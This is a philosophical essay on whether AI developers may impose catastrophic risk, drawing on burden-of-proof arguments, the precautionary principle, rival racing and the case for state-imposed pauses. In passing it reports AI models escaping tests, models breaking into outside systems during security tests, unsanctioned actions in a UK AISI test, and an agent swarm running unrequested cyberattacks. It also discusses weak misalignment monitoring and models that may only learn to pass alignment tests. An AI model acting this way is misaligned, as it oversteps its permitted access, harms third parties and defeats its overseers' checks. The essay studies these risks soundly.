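People can sometimes apply a risk threshold without agreeing on the size of the risk. Suppose nobody may impose more than a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. One person puts a company's contribution to that risk at 10%, another at 1% and a third at 0.1%. The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, but all three are above the threshold, so all three people should conclude that the company must stop. Their disagreement would affect that conclusion only if someone's estimate fell below the threshold.

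Some people's estimates do fall below it, so it has to be clear who must convince whom. Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developers. Similarly, if a demolition firm is about to bring down a block of flats and a passer-by says she saw somebody at a fifth-floor window, the firm has to send someone up to look, even if the light was poor and she can't prove it. The firm has to check because it is creating the danger, it is better placed than she is to find out, and somebody else will die if it guesses wrong.

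The firm wouldn't have to stop just because the passer-by had a bad feeling about the building. If it did, anyone could halt any project by imagining a disaster. So the burden of proof replaces a precise estimate with two rougher judgements: whether there is credible evidence of a serious danger, and whether the developer has shown that the danger is small. Both are still judgements about near-term risk, and the second requires some idea of what counts as small.

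Credible evidence has to be about the technology in question. Klotz (2026) argues for a duty of caution on evolutionary grounds in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. He observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. But a single intelligent species is a very small sample, and its history provides almost no evidence about a model that a company plans to train next year. Klotz doesn't conclude that AI research should stop.

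Better evidence comes from the systems themselves. BNN Bloomberg reports that no AI has yet intentionally caused major harm to humans, but that models in development at OpenAI and other companies have escaped from tests. These escapes don't show that a later model will kill anyone, but they are closer to a visible sign of danger than to a hunch, and they are enough to require an answer from the companies.

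### Anthropic's risk report as a test case

Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low in an August 2026 report, up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. A third is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

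How reassuring this is depends on what probabilities the words stand for. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. If the three judgements are independent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.4%. Someone could reasonably call that low, but it would amount to 32 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

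On October 20, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

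METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions.

The two ways of applying the constraint lead to different conclusions here. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, which supports Anthropic if the constraint concerns only the size of the risk and "low" means low enough to satisfy it. But Anthropic had not shown that the risk was low, so a critic who puts the burden of proof on developers can accept METR's best guess and still object.

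METR's reason for agreeing also weakens as models improve. In the illustration above, a later model that certainly had strong covert abilities would raise the risk from 0.4% to 2%, even if nothing else changed. So someone can think July's models were safe enough and still share Hubinger's fears about the next ten years.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict earlier in the year on the risk that a model might automate research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had surveyed a small number of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR changed its mind because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In March, METR (2026) had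 likewise based some of its confidence about the sabotage risk from the same model on weeks of public use without a major incident.

Evidence of this kind is good enough for deciding whether to keep using a model, but it can't justify the original decision to release it, because people had to bear the risk before anyone could collect the evidence. In the same way, the demolition firm can't defend its decision by pointing out afterwards that nobody was found in the rubble.

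People outside the company also struggle to check its case. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but it means that the people at risk have to take the conclusion on trust.

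Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of checking companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. She finds the companies' claims too imprecise to confirm or refute, and wants both the companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence.

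If she is right, no developer can currently prove that a much more capable system would be safe. A demolition firm that had no way of finding out whether the flats were empty would have to leave them standing, so developers can't reject the demand for proof as unfair just because they can't meet it. They could better argue that some of the evidence can come only from building the systems. This supports building them in small steps under tight control, provided the developer can show that each step is safe enough.

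### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb also had to ask whether their work might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that it couldn't happen. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project tested the first bomb in New Mexico.

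Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) that a fusion reaction can spread through the atmosphere only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the hot air loses energy as radiation. They made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Even so, they called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

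Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said years later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe objected that ignition was impossible. Taken at face value, Compton's figure allowed about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's figure.

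The atomic bomb case is a good precedent for the burden of proof. The physicists didn't wait for the public to prove that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they didn't need to forecast the next million years. They also had a theory from which they could work out what would have to be true for the disaster to happen. No comparable theory exists for AI. No equation relates a model's training to the goals it will have, and Anthropic's argument has to combine many judgements about what is likely.

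The atmosphere case is less encouraging about who should do the checking. Working in secret, the same small group proposed the bomb, assessed the danger and decided that the answer was good enough. They were right, but as Hansson warned, the largest part of a risk may be the chance that the experts are mistaken. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

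### The precautionary principle

Where no such calculation is possible, some people prefer not to use probabilities. Under the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to protect people from a serious threat.

Stephen Gardiner defends a limited version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrows from Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argues that following it is reasonable when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept the possible outcomes of the alternatives. The threats they consider must also be realistic.

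AI seems to meet some of these conditions. The probabilities are unreliable, and extinction is unacceptable. But a patient whom superintelligence might cure cares a great deal about the gains, and restraint guarantees little if other developers carry on. Deciding whether a threat is realistic also requires a rough judgement of its likelihood, so Gardiner's rule still needs some near-term forecasting.

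Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects people from dangerous drugs but lets others die while they wait for good ones. Similarly, a rule against anything that might lead to catastrophe would forbid building advanced AI, because it might kill us. The rule would also forbid not building it, because we might then face an engineered plague that AI could have stopped.

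Daniel Steel answers this in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring consistency. Anyone who applies the principle must say how much evidence of how much harm calls for a precaution, and then hold the precaution itself to the same standard. If a merely conceivable disaster is enough to justify stopping AI, then a merely conceivable disaster caused by stopping is enough to forbid it. If the standard is higher, such as a plausible mechanism and some early signs of it in real systems, AI may meet it while the story about the plague doesn't.

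Steel's answer works only as far as the evidence is lopsided. There is quite good evidence that if one company stopped, others would continue, and they might be less careful. Someone who judges precautions by their outcomes would have to compare that danger with the danger of the company continuing.

Another reply to Sunstein is that the constraint applies to what each agent does. A developer who builds a deadly system imposes a risk, but one who doesn't build it does not impose the risk that a rival creates, so the constraint doesn't forbid both building and not building. This reply depends on the developer being the one who imposes the risk, which developers have several reasons for denying.

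### Harm through the choices of an AI system or a user

A developer might say that it would never kill anyone, and that if a disaster happened, an AI system would have chosen to cause it. Hart and Honoré discuss similar cases between humans in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argue that when one person creates a situation and another freely and deliberately exploits it to do harm, we usually don't trace the harm back to the first person. If I leave a ladder in my garden and a burglar uses it to rob my neighbour, the burglar caused the loss.

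The comparison doesn't help the developer much. If an AI system isn't a responsible agent, the developer can't blame it for the harm, any more than an owner can blame a dangerous dog or a faulty machine. If it is a responsible agent, the developer still created it, shaped its character without being able to check the result, and gave it the means to do harm. The developer therefore shares the blame, as I would if I had trained the burglar and given him the ladder.

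Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected, and it could not reasonably have told those organisations that the matter was between them and the model.

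Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it shares responsibility with the developer for what followed, but this does not shift their responsibility to the model.

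None of this requires a forecast of what other people will do. The near-term risk estimate includes the chance that an AI system will choose to harm people.

Human users are different, because they clearly are responsible agents. A terrorist who used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon would be a murderer, and the company that made the chatbot would not be guilty in the same way. But the company may have imposed a risk on the victims. A chemist who sells deadly poison to anyone who asks endangers the town, even though every poisoner is to blame for his own crime. It matters how easily the company could have foreseen the misuse, and how much its product added to what the terrorist could already do.

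Judging the risk an AI product imposes requires forecasting how its users will behave. Even very rare intentions matter when a product is widely used. If one user in a hundred million would attempt mass murder, a product with 500 million users would have about five such users. This forecast is much easier than a long-run one because it covers only the next few years and companies can base it partly on records of attempted misuse.

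### Danger before release

A company could avoid the problem of malicious users by keeping its strongest models to itself. The earlier calculations for a series of AI models were based on the risk from each release, but a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. The models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that, for at least some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such agents might have access to the company's code, computers and research on later models, which few customers get.

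So "we haven't released it" is a weak defence for an AI developer. A model can endanger people before its release, just as a tiger kept in a flat endangers the neighbours before anyone opens the door. The people endangered by an unreleased model may be worse off than those neighbours, because they may not know it exists and so can neither object nor take precautions.

This defence doesn't require a forecast of what others will do either, unless the danger is that a rival or a foreign state will steal the model. But it makes near-term risks harder to estimate, since outsiders have much less evidence about models they can't use.

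### If a rival would build it anyway

The most common defence of AI companies is that somebody else would build the same systems. So8res describes company leaders as saying that they can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Chivers reports that Coxon said Anthropic was racing to build these systems first because it believed it was the only responsible company.

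One version of the defence is that a single company's decision makes no difference. Suppose two companies each build a system that is certain to kill everyone on the same day. Each can truthfully say that everyone would have died even if it had built nothing. If that excused them, eight billion people would be dead and nobody would have done wrong. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes nobody worse off. Similarly, if two gangs are planning to shoot a man, neither is entitled to fire just because the other is ready to.

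A more serious version is that the company makes everyone safer. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research much more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer overlooked George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

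Still, George wouldn't be putting anybody in more danger, and a careful AI company might say the same of itself. Suppose that if it stays in the race, there is a 4% chance that its own system kills everyone and a 4% chance that a rival's does. If it withdraws, less careful rivals take its place, and the chance that one of their systems kills everyone rises to 10%. By staying, the company imposes a 4% risk but lowers everyone's total risk from 10% to 8%. It could tell each person that they were safer because it had stayed, which is close to what contractualists ask for.

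On a strict reading of the duty, the company may not take a 4% chance of killing people who haven't agreed to it, whatever its rivals do. On a looser reading, a company imposes a risk only if it makes people worse off than they would otherwise be, and then the defence might succeed. The looser reading has some appeal. If an operation carries a 4% risk of death but makes the patient safer overall, we don't usually complain that the surgeon has endangered him, though we would complain if the surgeon operated after the patient had refused.

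The company's figures are also easy to reverse. Suppose its presence speeds up the race, because rivals copy its discoveries and cut corners to keep up. If their share of the risk were 8% instead of 4%, the total would be 12%, and everyone would be safer if the company withdrew. Choosing between these sets of figures requires forecasting how all the other companies would behave if one held back, and the strict reading made that forecast unnecessary.

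The developer is the one who needs the forecast, because it wants to use the forecast as an excuse. If the burden of proof lies with the developer, it has to give good evidence that people are safer because it stayed in the race, and can't just say that the effect of its withdrawal is unknown. Its own confidence is poor evidence, since every company in the race can believe that it is the most careful and at most one can be right. Even that one might not be careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026) points out about Anthropic, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

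The excuse also stops applying if the rivals stop racing. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany surrendered two months before the test in New Mexico, and the work went on. A company that is racing only because of its rivals should therefore keep checking whether they are still racing, and So8res argues that it also has a duty to do everything it can to change the situation. BNN Bloomberg reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a pause in development. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. These companies can hardly keep citing one another's determination as the reason they can't stop, although each can still point to developers who have made no such statement.

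## From a developer's duty to a pause imposed by others

Even if AI developers have a duty to stop, it doesn't follow that anyone else may make them stop. If I have promised to meet a friend for lunch, I ought to turn up, but neither my friend nor a passer-by may drag me to the restaurant.

The developers' duty is agent-relative, meaning it concerns what each developer does itself. Nozick contrasted such constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which gives everyone the goal of minimising violations by anybody. The two conflict when one violation would prevent several others. Suppose two reckless rivals will each impose a 3% risk of killing everyone unless a company wrecks them both by releasing a hacking system, which has its own 3% chance of escaping and killing everyone. Someone who wanted to minimise such acts would tell the company to release the system, because one risky act would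 replace two, but the constraint forbids it.

A government that accepts the constraint is therefore committed to not building such systems itself. But the constraint alone does not settle what, if anything, the government should do about a company that builds them.

Hardly anyone doubts that a bystander may stop a woman from playing Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, so this gap is easy to miss. But the lunch case shows that the woman's duty can't fully explain why the bystander may intervene. The permission might come from the housemate's right to protection, or from a general permission to defend people in danger. A state may also have its own duty to protect life. Each of these explanations needs premises that are missing from the argument against developers.

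### The right to protection and the state's duty

Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that every basic right creates three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to help those who have already lost it. If he is right, people exposed to the risk from AI have a claim to protection as well as one against the developers.

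It is harder to say who owes them this protection. Every developer can respect a Kenyan farmer's claim not to be endangered, simply by not doing anything dangerous, but only someone with power over the developers can protect her from them. The American government can close a laboratory in California and hers can't, but many Americans think their government owes much less to foreigners than to its own citizens. Protection also costs money that could pay for vaccines, so how much protection she can demand depends on how large the danger is and how much a pause would reduce it.

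In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already gives states a duty to regulate AI. They rely mainly on the right to life in human rights treaties, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. This right forbids states from killing people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from other threats to their lives. Private companies are developing much of the most advanced AI, and human rights law doesn't bind them directly. Under United Nations principles, companies should respect human rights, but these principles aren't legally binding.

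The main legal difficulty is uncertainty. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. A possible AI takeover some years away would hardly meet that standard. Druzin and colleagues appeal to a broader one from the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. The Committee wrote in 2019 that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The European Court has also applied the duty to dangerous activities near people's homes, such as a waste site and a reservoir. Druzin and colleagues combine these sources with the precautionary principle and conclude that states must act on AI without waiting for scientific consensus.

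The precedents are too weak to support this conclusion. Experts had warned officials about methane at the Istanbul waste site two years before an explosion there killed 39 people. AI researchers have also given warnings, but they can't identify the mechanism as precisely. Druzin and colleagues also cite a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, who feared that rising seas would make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated some of their other rights but not their right to life, partly because it still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, though this would be less convincing if Christiano is right to fear a takeover within three years.

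Even if the paper is right, it supports a duty to regulate AI, not specifically a duty to pause its development. Courts have let states choose how to meet such duties, and have mentioned licensing and supervision among the options. A state would have to impose a pause only if weaker measures didn't protect people well enough. The paper favours making developers prove that their products are safe, but acknowledges that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. On a more modest reading, the principle allows states to restrict a technology without requiring them to. That would help a government defend a pause in court, but not a citizen suing the government for failing to impose one.

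Patients could also appeal to the right to life, arguing that a pause breaches the state's duty to them. Druzin and colleagues note that the UN agency UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect life, for example against disease outbreaks.

According to the paper, the Kenyan farmer may have a claim against the United States, because some courts hold states responsible for harm abroad caused by activities on their own territory. But she would struggle to enforce it. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that the treaty's rights would not be directly enforceable in American courts. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The paper argues that the right to life binds every state anyway under customary law, but a rule that no court can enforce wouldn't stop a company from training its next model.

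### Defending other people

A bystander may stop a murder without any prior agreement. Most philosophers accept that people may defend others, but only against someone who is liable to defensive force, meaning that the force doesn't wrong them. The defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and many add that it must have a reasonable chance of success.

Jeff McMahan argued in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005) that people can be liable without being at fault. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. Because the driver, unlike the pedestrian, chose a risky activity, McMahan thinks the pedestrian may use even lethal force in self-defence. That seems harsh on the driver, but if a government halted an AI company's work, the company would lose money and nobody would be killed. The company could therefore be liable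 to a halt even if McMahan is wrong about the driver.

Necessity is harder to establish. Defence is necessary if no gentler method would protect people equally well, but the gentler method usually protects them slightly less. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. Halting the training of all the most capable models would reduce it to 2%, while compulsory inspections and safety limits would reduce it to 2.2%. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Lazar argued that a defender must ask whether the extra protection is worth the extra harm. Here the halt's extra 0.2 points would save 16 million people on average, so it might be necessary even though inspections and limits would achieve most of the reduction in risk. A government would have to estimate all three percentages to know whether it was.

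To judge proportionality, we compare the harm the defence causes with the harm it prevents. Closing a company's data centre is a small harm compared with even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people. But a pause would also affect people who are not liable to be harmed, such as patients who would wait longer for a cure, and harm to them is much harder to justify.

The requirement of a reasonable chance of success is controversial. Daniel Statman pointed out in 2008 that it seems to forbid a victim from fighting back against attackers she can't defeat, though hardly anyone thinks that would be wrong. He suggested that she may still resist in order to defend her honour. That reply doesn't help a government, because a hopeless pause would make patients wait longer for treatments for the sake of a gesture. The government therefore has to predict whether other countries and companies would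 continue development, and how carefully.

A developer deciding whether to stop could largely avoid long-run forecasts. People who want to stop the developer can't, because they also have to justify their own actions. But they may not always need much evidence. The passer-by who saw somebody at the window of the condemned flats may unplug the detonator after one glimpse, since this delays the demolition firm by only an hour. She would need much better evidence to justify breaking the foreman's arm. Similarly, a government needs less evidence for a three-month halt that it can easily reverse than for a permanent ban.

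None of these predictions concerns the far future. They cover the next few years and the people alive now.

The permission to defend others doesn't extend to private attacks on AI companies. Killing an engineer wouldn't stop a company with thousands of employees, and people who can vote, sue and protest have gentler methods. A government is much more likely to meet the conditions for defence, because it can restrict every company in its territory at once, under public rules that the companies can challenge in court.

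### Stopping, refusing, arguing and enforcing

Some ways of acting on the case against AI developers need far more justification than others, and a developer stopping its own work needs the least. If it is imposing a serious risk without an excuse, it should stop whether or not others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The constraint against imposing risk is more demanding than this, at least if developers bear the burden of proof, because they would then have to stop until they could show that the risk was small.

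Employees can refuse to help. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, decided to leave the industry. To justify leaving, someone in his position has to believe that the company is doing wrong and that his work contributes to it, but not that resigning will slow the company down. A getaway driver should turn down a bank robbery even if the robbers can easily find another driver. The choice is less clear for an employee who tests models for dangerous behaviour, since she might make people safer by staying.

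Publicly arguing for a pause doesn't force anyone to do anything, so it usually takes little more than an honest belief to justify it. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. Someone could sign this without accusing their employer of wrongdoing or wanting an immediate pause. People who campaign for a compulsory pause are asking the state to use force, so they should have some reason to think it would be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. They need less evidence than the legislators who vote on it, because legislators are responsible for checking the campaigners' case.

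Enforcing a pause requires the most justification. The government needs evidence that the companies are imposing a serious risk and that the pause meets the conditions for defence. It also needs the legal authority to impose the pause. It would be consistent for someone to resign from an AI company, urge others to resign, and still vote against a ban because they expected it to fail.

### What a pause would do to people

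In March 2023 an open letter called for an immediate six-month pause on developing more advanced AI, but no pause followed. Opponents argued that researchers could make AI safe only by studying advanced systems, so a pause would waste time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agreed that pausing had made little sense in 2023, because research on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the same argument now supports slowing down, because researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

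Others objected in 2023 that a pause by a single company or country would help whoever was least careful, and this argument has changed less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) reports an AI company's warning that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider public deliberation. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

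The most alarming objection was that enforcing a long pause could lead to tyranny. As chips and training methods improve, more people can afford to train dangerous systems, so enforcement would need ever closer surveillance and perhaps a world government. One opponent put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if the world enforced a pause, and the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at only 1 to 2%. Supporters replied that they wanted treaties and inspections, and that controls on nuclear weapons had not led to a world dictatorship. In 2026 the worry about concentrated power also appears as an argument for restraint. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned both of losing control of powerful AI and of a few organisations controlling it.

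Someone who thinks only about outcomes would add up these downsides and compare them with the benefits. If reasons against harming are stronger than reasons to benefit (the harm-benefit asymmetry), it also matters whether a pause would harm people or merely fail to benefit them.

Coercion does harm. Officials harm people when they fine or imprison them for training a model, though this may be justified if those people were endangering everyone. It is harder to justify watching millions of innocent computer owners to find the few who break the rules.

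Creating a powerful enforcement agency may also impose a risk on everyone it could later oppress. The constraint applies to governments too, so its defenders can't ignore that risk. A 30% chance of tyranny would rule out almost any pause, although that seems far too high for inspections of only very large data centres. Some opponents add that the tyranny might be permanent and so destroy much of humanity's future. That is a long-run forecast, but people can object to oppressing those alive now without one.

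If a pause let a less careful company take the lead and cause a disaster, that company would do the harm. The government that imposed the pause would have made that harm easier to do, which is usually less serious than doing it. But Amodei argues that carefully built AI is among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. A government that shut down a defence people already relied on would come much closer to harming them itself.

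Delayed treatments are the disputed case. A company that stops its own research withholds its own help, so at worst it allows people to die. A state that enforces a pause blocks help that someone else was going to give. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), McMahan imagines a person jumping from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has set up. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves his own net to catch two others, he only lets the jumper die.

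Like the enemy, the state blocks help that isn't its own. But the treatments don't exist yet, so the state isn't removing help that is already in place. Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved belongs in a third category, separate from killing and letting die.

It also matters whether the patients have a claim to this particular help. Suppose a man is drowning, and a rescuer can reach him in time only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. Someone who takes the boat's keys prevents the rescue but doesn't wrong the drowning man, because he had no right to a rescue that endangered the swimmers. Similarly, if AI developers are wrongly endangering everyone, a government that stops them doesn't seem to wrong the patients. But this reply assumes that the developers are doing wrong. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will say that the government is denying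 patients help for no good reason.

The reply also applies only to treatments that depend on the dangerous work. A pause that stopped companies from building narrow systems for designing drugs would block safe ways of saving patients, and switching off a system that doctors already used would be like pulling away the net. The constraint therefore supports a pause on the most dangerous systems much more strongly than it supports a halt on all AI.

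### Alexander's search for a rule

These questions already divide people who worry about AI. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a movement split between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win the AI race and people who want to pause or ban the research. Each side suspects the other of breaking a constraint, or "deontological bar".

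People who favour a pause suspect that it is wrong to support any company in the race, even one less dangerous than its rivals. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether respondents would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. People who work with the companies have doubts about mass campaigning because it might mean allying with politicians as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, spreading crude slogans, and attracting violent people to a peaceful movement.

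Alexander looks for a rule that could settle the matter, and first considers asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This test rules out assassinating elected leaders, since every leader has some armed opponent who thinks the country would be better off without them. But it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, because a world without armies would be better.

Alexander then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, and assassination is still wrong. But the rule would also let him exaggerate a good charity's merits on his blog, because so many people already spread mild misinformation online.

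His best attempt is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down and you would be following it while your enemy broke it. Ukraine would face disaster if it disarmed alone, but an honest blogger doesn't automatically lose. Alexander can't say how many readers the blogger would have to lose before lying became acceptable. He concludes that neither side is breaking a constraint at the moment, because thousands of people already work for AI companies and nearly every political movement campaigns for mass support. He admits that his reasoning about the companies would also let someone take the guard's job.

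His final rule might forbid that job if we read the exception strictly. If a man refuses to become a guard and a crueller man takes his place, the prisoners suffer, not the man who refused. Ukraine, by contrast, would itself be defeated by an invading army if it held back. Someone who supports a careful AI company could still claim the exception, because she expects to die along with everyone else if a reckless company wins. So the rule treats the two cases differently depending on whether the person who holds back is among the victims, which seems irrelevant to whether a guard may beat prisoners.

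The victims' claims explain these cases better. Prisoners have a claim against each guard who beats them, however many other guards do the same. Ukraine may keep its army because the army defends people from attack. The blogger's readers have done nothing that would entitle him to deceive them. A country with elections can remove a bad leader without killing anyone.

The guard's case is still difficult even if the prisoners beg him to take the job. A guard who smuggles in food and hurts nobody wrongs none of them, but one who beats them 90% as hard as his colleagues do probably wrongs them, unless their plea amounts to consent. Similarly, it matters what work an employee of an AI company does. Testing a model's safeguards is more like smuggling in food, while making the next model more powerful, at least if that model would endanger people, is more like joining in the beatings.

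### The calls for restraint in autumn 2026

Amodei published his September essay a few days after Coxon announced his departure. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed on the need for a slower pace. BNN Bloomberg overstated what Amodei and Altman wanted when it described their statements and Musk's as a call for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and Kanchwala reports that Altman said it does not mean stopping innovation.

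Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating safety standards and the pace of progress among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Downes doubted that the measures matched the danger Amodei described.

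In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how far AI could take over its own improvement. He also rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful developers can reduce the risk. They can, but people can still object to the risk that remains, just as passengers can object to a taxi driver jumping the canal even if he has made the jump safer by fitting better brakes.

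Amodei's reasons are mainly about outcomes. He says he founded Anthropic because he believed it could lower the overall risk from AI. This treats risk as a total to minimise, while an agent-relative constraint applies to the risk that Anthropic itself imposes. He comes closer to a duty when he says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports him on liability but objects, also mostly because of outcomes, that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its efforts to lead encourage others to race.

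On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

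Altman and Brockman sound more like people who accept a constraint. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the goal that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gives it as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Someone who cared only about outcomes could make the same commitment if they valued human control highly enough.

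The difference would matter if OpenAI came to believe that building a dangerous system was the best way to stop a rival from building a worse one. It should build the system if it only wants to maximise the chance that humans stay in control, but if it accepts a constraint, it should refuse at least until the stakes become extraordinary. The commitment also allows considerable risk, because a company can sincerely refuse to surrender human control while accepting a 5% chance of losing it by accident.

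## The argument that constraints on harm forbid almost everything

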